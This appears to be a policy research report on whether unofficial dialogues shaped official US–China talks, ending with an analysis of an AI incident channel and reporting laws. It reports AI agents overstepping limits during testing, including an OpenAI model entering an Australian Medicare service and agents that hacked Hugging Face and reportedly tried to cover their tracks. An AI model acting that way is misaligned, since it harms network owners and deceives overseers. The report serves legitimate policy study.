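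### The US–China cyber commitment of 2015

In 2009, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, began a dialogue on cyber security with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has ties to China's Ministry of State Security. The dialogue was Track 1.5 because serving officials from both countries took part alongside scholars. The meetings were meant to reduce misunderstandings and find areas for cooperation, and in 2011 they included two simulations of a cyber crisis.

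In September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, he and President Obama promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. The promise, as quoted by Kimmel, covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", not ordinary spying on governments. G20 leaders adopted similar language two months later.

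American pressure explains the timing of China's decision much better than the dialogue does, even though the right officials had discussed the subject there for six years. The distinction between commercial theft and other espionage was already American policy. US officials had pressed it in public since 2013, and in 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. By the summer of 2015 the White House was preparing sanctions, and Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate shortly before the summit. The dialogue may have helped Chinese officials understand what the Americans wanted, but showing that would require a Chinese account of how the decision was made, or a proposal from the meetings that predates the official position.

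For a time the commitment appeared to work. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in intrusions by groups it linked to China. However, the fall had begun in 2014, before the summit, and a reorganisation of the Chinese military may have contributed. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two men whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against companies. American officials accused China of breaking its promise, which China denied.

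Kimmel calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable" and blames its reliance on intent, which neither government trusted the other to judge. Hackers who copy the design of a jet engine may be working for an air force, a manufacturer or both, and the stolen files look the same in each case. The agreement also had no independent body to examine complaints. A few more rounds of unofficial dialogue might have exposed the weakness, but perhaps neither government would have signed a stricter text.

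### The Geneva Dialogue

Switzerland's foreign ministry launched the Geneva Dialogue on Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace in 2018. DiploFoundation, a Swiss-Maltese organisation that trains diplomats, runs it. Companies are central to the dialogue, which is unusual among these cases. Microsoft, Huawei and the Russian security company Kaspersky have taken part, along with academics and civil society groups.

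Here ideas passed mainly from governments to companies. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace. Participants in the Geneva Dialogue discussed what companies and others should do to support them. The dialogue's main product, the *Geneva Manual* of December 2023, covers two of the norms, on supply chain security and on reporting software flaws.

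The manual is a definite result, and it shows that companies from rival countries can work on common guidance. The norms came first, so the manual is not evidence that the dialogue changed government policy. Its effect on companies is also hard to show, because a company that improves the way it handles software flaws may be responding to its customers or to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which makes such practices compulsory.

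### What separates strong evidence from weak

The table gives Pugwash two rows, because the evidence on the test ban differs so much from the evidence on missile defence.

| Dialogue | Dates and participants | Proposal | Official outcome | Evidence of a link | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash: test ban | 1957 onwards; scientists from East and West | Sealed, unmanned seismic stations (1962) | Negotiators discussed sites; the 1963 treaty did not use the idea | Strong for reaching negotiators, weak for the treaty | US officials had suggested unmanned stations; missile crisis |
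| Pugwash: missile defence | Mainly 1964–67; American and Soviet scientists | Limits on missile defences | ABM Treaty, 1972 | Strong that scientists changed their minds; moderate that leaders listened | Soviet doubts about the technology; wish for an agreement |
| Dartmouth Conferences | 1960 onwards; prominent private citizens | None specific to the test ban | Test ban, 1963 | Weak for the conferences, good for Cousins as a messenger | Kennedy used Cousins as a personal envoy |
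| NRDC and Soviet Academy | 1986 onwards; private American and Soviet state scientists | Seismic stations at test sites | Larger joint network from 1988; no test ban | Strong for the network, moderate for wider arms control | Moscow had accepted the principle in 1979 |
| CSIS and CICIR | 2009 onwards; officials and scholars | No known forerunner of the 2015 text | Obama–Xi commitment, 2015 | Weak | Criminal charges and threat of sanctions |
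| Geneva Dialogue | 2018 onwards; Swiss government, companies, experts | Guidance on existing UN norms | *Geneva Manual*, 2023; no known change in state policy | Strong for the manual, weak for policy | Governments wrote the norms first; new regulation |

The evidence is best where participants proposed something specific enough to recognise later, such as a sealed seismic station, and where government papers survive. The sealed stations are better documented than the conversations about missile defence, though the conversations probably mattered more. In the two most successful cases, the people who took the ideas to Soviet leaders were senior scientists within the state, and the leaders already had reasons to want what they proposed. Official participation doesn't explain why some dialogues had more influence, since the cyber dialogue included officials and has a weaker claim to it, while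 the seismic project succeeded by bypassing a foreign ministry.

AI dialogues have some of these advantages. Participants can propose particular tests and definitions, and Brookings published its group's shared positions on military AI before the official talks of 2024 began, so historians will have dated texts to compare. Several Chinese participants advise their government, as Velikhov did, though none is known to have the personal access to the leader that he had. But there are so many Track 2 dialogues on AI that an idea in an official text could have come from any of them, or from a published paper. The Soviet archives opened because the state collapsed, so the Chinese equivalents are unlikely to open soon.

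The largest difference is who controls what needs checking. Any seismologist can record the waves from an underground explosion, and the NRDC's scientists did not work for the weapons laboratories. The developer of a closed AI model controls access to it, so a private group that wanted to repeat the 1986 experiment would do best to start with open models.

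## Whether unofficial AI talks shaped the official US–China talks

The US and Chinese governments have held official talks on AI at least twice, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also made a joint commitment on AI and nuclear weapons and agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Unofficial groups had already suggested steps similar to most of these, so they could have influenced the governments. It is harder to tell whether the governments would have taken the same steps anyway.

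### The official talks, 2023 to 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed an official AI dialogue at their San Francisco summit on 15 November 2023. The two governments needed six months to arrange the first meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and never held a second. The Americans had come to Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese had come to complain about export controls.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Concordia AI, the two sides did not formally discuss AI risks again until Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that the presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements. He said they would aim to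 keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks.

The official talks took about four months to start. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that China was still deciding which ministries to send and wanted technical rather than political discussions. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). The negotiators kept chip controls out of the talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the conversation the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China,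 US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The weekend's talks also covered tariffs and a new Board of Trade.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced the results late on the last evening in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where China used "AI", and promised the next exchange "by November", where China wrote "in November".

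The Trump administration also rejected global rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview. The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two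 countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump calls for more cooperation on super intelligence. Xinhua does not mention an agreement on military decisions. There may well be one, but neither government appears to have published its wording, and the main evidence for it is Bessent's interview.

### The exchange due in November

By 5 December 2026, neither government appeared to have announced that the promised AI exchange had taken place, and no list of participants was public. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent as saying around 11 November that the countries had launched a new dialogue, but he may have meant the September agreement. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the exchange as due, with no date. The two governments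 may have met without announcing it, or Washington could count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, though it does not seem to have described the conversation that way.

There is no sign that companies have joined the official talks. Sedensky names only government representatives in describing the New York meeting. The word "intergovernmental" in China's May announcement also suggests that companies would not take part. In a July Brookings podcast with Ryan Hass, R. David Edelman said that at the United Nations the word generally means companies and civil society are not invited. A company could still have advised either delegation beforehand without anyone announcing it.

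Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump has said that Xi will attend (RIA Novosti, *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said that Washington had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents. That makes new G20 rules on AI unlikely, but a bilateral announcement is still possible. Trade may take up most of the time, because the two countries still have to settle their tariff cuts and their trade truce expires on 10 January (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

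### Comparing proposals with outcomes

Two unofficial texts are especially useful for comparison because each records what a whole group agreed and came before the official steps it resembles. In spring 2024, shortly before the Geneva talks, Brookings published the shared positions from the dialogue it had held with Tsinghua University since 2019. In October 2025, a different group of American and Chinese former officials, academics and industry experts met in Beijing and issued a consensus agreement, which appears in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). Individual participants in such dialogues also published their own proposals in 2026.

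| Official step | Earlier unofficial proposal | Similarity | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Brookings–Tsinghua group, spring 2024 | Close in wording | US policy since 2022 |
| Agreement to hold AI talks, May 2026 | Consensus agreement, October 2025 | Same general idea | The Geneva talks; public calls by Chinese experts |
| Chip controls left out of New York talks, September 2026 | Ryan Hass, July 2026: agree on the agenda first | Similar method | Officials' experience in Geneva |
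| Incident channel, September 2026 | Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, May 2026 | Same idea, no shared detail | Cold War hotline; AI incidents that summer |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Brookings–Tsinghua group, spring 2024 | Loose; no published text | Each government's existing position |

### The nuclear statement

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that people, rather than AI systems, must control the final decision on using nuclear weapons and take responsibility for it. About six months later, Biden and Xi adopted much the same principle but left out the responsibility clause. These two statements are the closest match between an unofficial AI text and an official one.

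However, the experts reported the nuclear principle as common ground and recommended other subjects to the two governments. They suggested talks on AI-enabled cyberattacks against hospitals, dams and power grids, AI help with making dangerous pathogens, and deepfakes that interfere in elections. None of these suggestions led to a comparable commitment under Biden. If the dialogue had set the governments' agenda, one might expect at least one of its recommendations to have got further.

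American officials were also already familiar with the idea. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. In early May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar promise. The dialogue therefore did not need to persuade American officials in 2024, and any influence it had was probably on the Chinese government.

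Chinese scholars who had accepted the principle in private could have assured their government that it would impose few restrictions. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, described a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems as unrealistic, according to Concordia AI. The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China could accept it and still use AI to analyse radar data, for example. No Chinese official is known to have said that scholars gave the government this assurance.

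A former senior American official who took part in another long-running unofficial series told DefenseScoop anonymously that, without Track 2 dialogues, AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven results of the presidents' 2023 summit in San Francisco. The former official said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they could recommend it to their leaders.

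The group had access to part of the US government. Its American members met Pentagon officials responsible for policy and emerging technology before a session in Thailand in May 2024, and planned to meet them again afterwards. They could have passed the group's ideas to the Pentagon this way. But the meetings DefenseScoop describes took place six months after the San Francisco summit, so they are not evidence of what happened before it. The presidents also had other reasons to discuss AI. Chatbots had made it a subject for governments in 2023, and the United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety two weeks before the summit.

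### The consensus agreement of October 2025

The National Committee's group met on 28–31 October 2025, after official contact on AI had lapsed. Its members said unofficial talks were often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange". They asked both governments to start bilateral talks on AI safety and security, with some urgency, and wanted unofficial dialogues formally linked to official ones in 2026. About six and a half months after the meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks.

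The request for talks was so general that its influence is hard to trace. The governments had already held such talks in 2024, so anyone who wanted more could ask to revive them. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did so at Davos in January 2026, and the following month in Munich, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

Official diplomacy may also have influenced the unofficial group. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on the last day of the group's meeting, and in its agreement the group welcomed the détente and expected high-level contact throughout 2026. Its members had noticed that relations were improving and sensibly wanted to use the opportunity, so the improvement might explain both their proposal and the presidents' decision.

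The agreement's more distinctive proposals are a better test of its influence. One was a high-level dialogue among leading AI companies and safety experts on loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. It was to be protected from pressures in the wider relationship. The governments have announced nothing like it. The group also wanted each country to promise not to hack the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure, but neither of the September texts, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, includes that promise. Its advice to involve AI companies, so that officials would not talk only to each other, has had no visible effect.

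Testing is a partial exception. The group thought the two countries could make their evaluation methods compatible sooner than they could agree on uniform standards. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent included pre-release checks on advanced systems in the expected American agenda for November, according to EconoTimes. China's public summary did not list them, and pre-release checks are a broader idea than compatible methods.

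The governments did nearly the opposite of what the group wanted on global rules. The group had asked them to promote AI safety "red lines" through the United Nations and to work towards a minimal global framework. Kratsios ruled out anything of the kind within a day or two of the September agreement. An accurate record of the dialogue's influence should include this failure alongside the official talks it had hoped for.

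### Incidents and military decisions

On 12 May 2026, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao Qian listed communication mechanisms for AI incidents among several narrow subjects on which the two countries could cooperate. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested incident reporting and early warning. Their articles appeared four months before Bessent's proposal in New York. Xiao is a leading member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so some of her American colleagues had probably heard the idea from her by then.

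The sequence of events doesn't suggest that Chinese scholars simply persuaded their government, though. They published the idea, but the US government formally proposed it, and China waited several days before publicly accepting. If Xiao had persuaded Beijing in May, one might have expected China to propose the channel itself. Chinese officials may only have found the offer easier to accept because their own experts had already recommended something similar. Cai had warned that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone, so it may have helped that respected Chinese scholars could claim the idea as partly theirs.

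The idea for the channel could have arisen without any unofficial dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some observers compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". The governments have not said which incidents would count or who would answer a warning, so the agreement contains nothing distinctive enough to match with an earlier proposal.

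The unofficial group that met in Thailand had worked on a related problem in more depth. In one of its exercises, one country's AI-guided weapon killed a pilot from the other. The participants realised that neither government would believe the other's claim that the algorithm was at fault. They then drafted standards for investigating such accidents, including some assurance that the weapon would stay out of use until its owner had fixed the fault. One American participant thought the exercise had shown the Chinese that general principles were not enough. No such detail appears in the official agreement, but if investigation rules are later published, they would be worth comparing with this group's draft.

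The agreement that Bessent described after Shenzhen resembles another Brookings–Tsinghua position from 2024, that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. But both presidents could equally have been repeating their own governments' policies. Bessent had already made human authority over consequential decisions part of the American agenda, and Xi's statement that AI must always remain under human control closely follows the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Only an agreed text with a more unusual definition of human involvement would show that the experts had contributed.

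In May, Sun had suggested a different next step: extending the 2024 nuclear understanding to other nuclear powers, including Russia. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported that the three leaders met in November and announced agreements on nuclear risks. Those agreements would be connected to Sun's idea only if they included a provision on AI.

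### Summits, hacking and the summer's incidents

The presidents' meetings explain the timing of the agreements better than the unofficial dialogues do. The 2023 endorsement, the 2024 nuclear statement and all the agreements of 2026 came at or just after a meeting between the two leaders. Hass observed in July that Trump and Xi had announced the AI talks in May knowing that they would meet again in September, which created an expectation of progress. A dialogue and a warning channel were convenient results because neither required concessions on chips or tariffs.

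Trump may also have had a domestic reason. Prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter regulation of AI, while he argued that slowing down would help China catch up. Talks with China let him show concern about the risks without limiting American companies.

Alarm about hacking is a more convincing explanation than the unofficial talks for why the presidents chose to announce something on AI in May. In April Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. On 13 May, during Trump's visit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked think tank, cited Mythos as an example of rapidly advancing capabilities whose risks had become a global problem. Bessent said that month that he wanted to keep powerful models from non-state actors. In July Hass thought that cyber threats and attacks on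 critical infrastructure worried the two governments most.

This explanation and the case for unofficial influence can both be true. A frightening new model gives officials a reason to act but not a proposal, and they may then pick up an idea that experts have already worked out. Jones similarly observed that governments are most receptive when they are looking for a new approach. The unofficial dialogues might therefore have affected the content of the official talks even if they played no part in the decision to hold them.

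The incidents of summer 2026 cannot explain the May agreement, because they happened later. They could explain why Bessent talked about non-state actors in May but proposed warnings about incidents in September. In one June incident, according to OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records about individual patients. Whether such cases influenced Bessent depends partly on when he learned of them. Xiao had proposed incident communication before June, so the idea did not depend on these events, though they may have made it more attractive.

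The choice of negotiators also weakens the case for unofficial influence. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams consist mainly of national security specialists, whose contacts are probably in defence and foreign ministries. The 2026 talks were part of trade consultations between the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice premier. An argument that had convinced the Pentagon or China's foreign ministry would still have had to reach those two officials. But Bessent's department has little experience of AI, so he may have needed outside advice more than the Pentagon did, and it would be useful to know whom he asked.

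### What records could settle it

The available evidence shows that unofficial groups published several of these ideas before the governments adopted them, and that at least one group briefed American officials. It does not show that any official changed a proposal or decision because of what they heard. Influence seems most plausible in China's acceptance of the nuclear statement, where Tsinghua scholars had examined a nearly identical principle and a ministry was willing to listen to them. It seems least plausible in the decision to resume talks in May 2026, because several other explanations are each sufficient.

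The most useful American papers on the nuclear statement would be the drafts and briefing notes from the months before November 2024. If a White House official wrote then that China might agree because its experts already had, that would be strong evidence that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue shaped the statement. The public can request records from Biden's White House from January 2030, five years after he left office, although classified papers may stay closed for much longer. A Chinese ministry's notes on the same negotiation would be more valuable, since China was the government that had to be persuaded, but they are less likely to become public.

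The incident channel might be easier to trace. Treasury documents can already be requested under freedom-of-information law, though officials would probably withhold many of them as classified or as internal deliberations. The first dated draft of the "notification mechanism", with the names of those who suggested it, would largely settle whether unofficial talks shaped it. Interviews with Treasury staff who had never attended an unofficial dialogue would help too.

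The conveners could release some evidence themselves. Brookings and Tsinghua sent summary reports to government departments, and could publish the dates and recommendations without naming any speaker. The National Committee could say which offices received its 2025 agreement and whether any replied. If the two governments publish definitions for their incident channel, anyone can compare them with the glossary of AI risk terms that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams began in 2025.

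## What mixed dialogues can deliver on AI incidents

Of everything the two governments agreed in September 2026, the incident channel depends most on people outside government, because the company that runs an AI model is usually best placed to discover what the model has done. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes the channel in only one sentence, in which the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Stan points out that the White House text does not define "incident".

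Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system in New York for incidents that threaten national security, and he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the ...", as Sedensky reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). He described the new channels between the two countries on 10 November at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The National Committee also runs one of the unofficial dialogues, so several of the people who had asked for official talks may have been in the audience. EconoTimes reported that Bessent described a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. "Serious" may cover more than threats to national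 security, or he may just have chosen a milder word for the occasion.

The governments have not disclosed what would justify a warning, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what kinds of notifications they would send each other. Nothing public indicates that either side would have to reply.

The companies' role is just as unclear. Before the New York talks, Washington suggested that AI labs in both countries should "police themselves" and tell each other what they know about cyberattacks involving AI, according to an anonymous source in Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The published descriptions of the channel do not mention companies, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) calls private-sector involvement a key missing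 element. The governments may have settled some of these points in private, and they have good reason to keep details such as telephone numbers secret. But the definition of an incident would be of little use to the companies that have to apply it if it were kept secret too.

Military incidents might not go through this channel. Xinhua's list separately mentions a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention that the two armed forces intend to conclude, but does not connect it with AI. Earlier in September, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). If both this channel and a military one are set up, someone will have to decide which to use when a civilian model gets into a military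 network.

### The route of a warning

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese company's network during a test. The American engineers have the logs, so they can work out which model did it, what task they had given it and which machines it reached. The Chinese company may notice the intrusion first, but it probably can't tell whether the cause is a criminal, a spy or a test that went wrong.

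The American company then has to decide whether the event is serious. It has the authority to do so, within legal limits, but lacks some of the knowledge. Its engineers may be unable to tell whether the network belongs to a toy manufacturer or to a supplier of the Chinese navy, though an intelligence agency probably could. The company's lawyers will also point out that a written report could become evidence in a lawsuit.

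If the company does decide to tell the US government, it needs to know whom to call. That is not obvious when the officials who understand models and those with influence work in different agencies. A company in a hurry might tell several officials, or only one it already knows.

The government then decides whether to warn Beijing, which only it can do officially. But the officials who decide know little beyond what the company has told them. They may fear that a warning will expose a weakness in an American model, spoil a summit or sound like a confession to a cyberattack. They may also want to check that no American agency was involved in the intrusion. These are all reasons to wait, and only someone senior can overrule them.

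In the last step, the warning has to reach the Chinese company. Beijing can order the company to disconnect its machines, but it needs technical details to identify the company and the machines, and American officials will probably have removed some of those details before sending the warning. The Chinese engineers will then have questions that only the American developer can answer. Unless the two companies are allowed to talk directly, every question and answer has to pass through both governments.

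Warnings from China would often have to start with someone other than the developer, because Chinese companies release most of their models openly. If someone in a third country downloads a Chinese model and it attacks an American hospital, the developer has no logs and may learn about the attack from the news. The hospital's security contractor would have the best evidence. Bessent's description covers incidents involving a country's own models, but Beijing might not accept that a modified copy on a foreign server counts as its own.

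### An intrusion in Australia

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' networks during internal testing (Biddle 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). In the best-known case, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models, in July. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics service is a more useful case for assessing Track 1.5 dialogue because the victim was a foreign government.

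An OpenAI research model entered a restricted part of the service on 18 June. OpenAI informed Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to the dates in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the company sent the news to a public inbox. He also complained that it had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

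Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that reveal worries in Canberra, and delays there as well as at the company. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian parliament in October and described new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents.

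A warning channel can shorten only the part of the 84 days that came after OpenAI knew about the intrusion, so it matters how long that part was. The use of a public inbox is easier to judge, because Australia is a close American ally with one of the world's better-known cyber security agencies, and a company that wanted to reach the right person there quickly should have been able to. If it still used a general address, it would probably have done no better in a country where it has fewer contacts.

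The same events could have been much more dangerous if the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry. Chinese investigators who spotted the intrusion in June might have traced it to servers used by an American company that lets US agencies test its models. Without an explanation, they would reasonably have suspected espionage. If Chinese officials had then asked the US government about it, American officials might have truthfully denied any knowledge, and a later admission from OpenAI would have made the denial look like a lie. If nobody in China had noticed the intrusion, the trouble would have started with the disclosure, because a foreign company's confession to a break-in, sent to a public inbox, looks rather like a fraud. The message would also have arrived 13 days before Xi's state visit to Washington, when both governments might have preferred not to receive it.

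The incident channel did not exist in June, but it would have made little difference, because the US government could not have passed on a warning it had not received. The channel would have helped only after OpenAI told US officials, or if Beijing had used it to ask a question and those officials had known which companies to call.

In another incident, no company could have raised the alarm. Biddle relays a CNN report that in the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Only the US military knew what had happened, and it had strong reasons not to tell China. The model did what the analyst asked, though badly, and did not escape. An agreed definition that covered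 only runaway models would therefore miss this case, even though it probably came closer to causing a war than the incidents involving Medicare and Hugging Face.

### What companies already have to report

Incident-reporting laws could supply these dialogues with information, and they offer a starting point for a shared definition of an AI incident. The laws in Europe, California, New York and China are quite different.

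| Rules | Who reports to whom | Main triggers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the 2025 code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cyber breaches | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most other harm |
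| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Close to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
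| China's cyber security incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025 | Network operators, to regulators, police or the Cyberspace Administration | Cyber incidents above a set severity, whether or not AI caused them | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for most other operators |

The Medicare intrusion would probably not have triggered a report in California. It injured nobody, and the state defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face agents reportedly tried to cover their tracks, but the deception trigger applies only when a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's shorter deadline would not help with an event outside the definition. The European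 code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, comes closest to covering the case because it includes cyber breaches that hurt no one. A company could still argue that the code does not cover a research model that broke into a computer in Canberra.

China's measures instead require the operator of a damaged network to report, usually within hours, and the trigger is the effect on the network or its data. Beijing could therefore learn the same day that someone had broken into an important Chinese system, while Washington might wait weeks to hear from the company that knew the cause. The first message through the channel would probably often be a question from the victim's side. Neither government has described the channel as a place to ask questions, but it would be sensible to allow for them.

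The deadlines also start at different moments. California's begins when the developer discovers an incident, New York's when the developer determines that one has occurred, and the European code's when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that spends three weeks deciding whether an event counts as an incident could still meet New York's 72-hour deadline. None of the four sets of rules requires anyone to warn a foreign government. California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government but doesn't have to, and no federal law on frontier AI requires developers to report there directly. The American side of the channel therefore relies mostly on companies reporting voluntarily.

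### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China already have direct lines, including one between their presidents, set up in 1998, and one between their defence ministries, set up in 2008. These and less formal contacts have worked poorly in emergencies. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, and for hours the US ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials by telephone. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

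Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, attributes the silence to how the Chinese system makes decisions. She says no official wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer", and junior officers have little freedom to act on their own. Sceptics raised similar doubts about AI hotlines early on. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) called an AI incident hotline "of questionable value" because of the problems with earlier hotlines.

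The Belgrade case is the most worrying precedent for AI, because the country that had caused harm by mistake was trying to say so. A developer's government would be in the same position after an intrusion like the one in Australia. The balloon dispute, by contrast, was over China's own conduct, and Beijing may have decided that it had nothing to gain from talking. Calls do sometimes get through, as in 2020, when Pentagon leaders reached their Chinese counterparts to deny that the United States was planning an attack, a question Beijing badly wanted answered.

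If Freeman is right, the channel will not settle a crisis that develops in minutes, and the crises that worry Jiang might develop that fast. In Jiang's example, a defensive AI system responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. A message that asks for nothing in return could still be useful. Jiang suggests that a government could say an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The receiving officer would only need permission to confirm that the message had arrived and pass it upwards, which is much less for Beijing to approve in advance than a conversation.

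The receiver would still have to believe the message. A government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack would also have reason to call it an accident, so the message needs some detail that the receiver can check. The companies are the most likely source of such details.

### What a mixed dialogue can prepare

By mid-2024, Track 2 meetings on AI had already done some of the groundwork by clarifying terms, reviewing case studies and simulating conflicts involving AI. China-US Focus described the simulations as especially valuable and recommended that people from industry join in. The glossary that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams began in 2025 is an obvious place to define "AI incident". The group could test a draft definition on known cases. If it excluded the Chinese ship, for example, the participants would have to say whether they intended that.

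A severity scale would need more input from companies. The laws mostly measure harm to people, property or infrastructure, which suits a regulator but is less useful for preventing a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers. A scale for the channel could also consider whether anybody had told the model to act as it did, whether the activity had stopped, and whether it had reached a system in the other country. The Medicare intrusion would rank low on harm but high enough on the other criteria to justify a call. Engineers can tell the group which of these facts a company is likely to know on the first day, and officials can say which are urgent enough for their ministry to wake someone at night.

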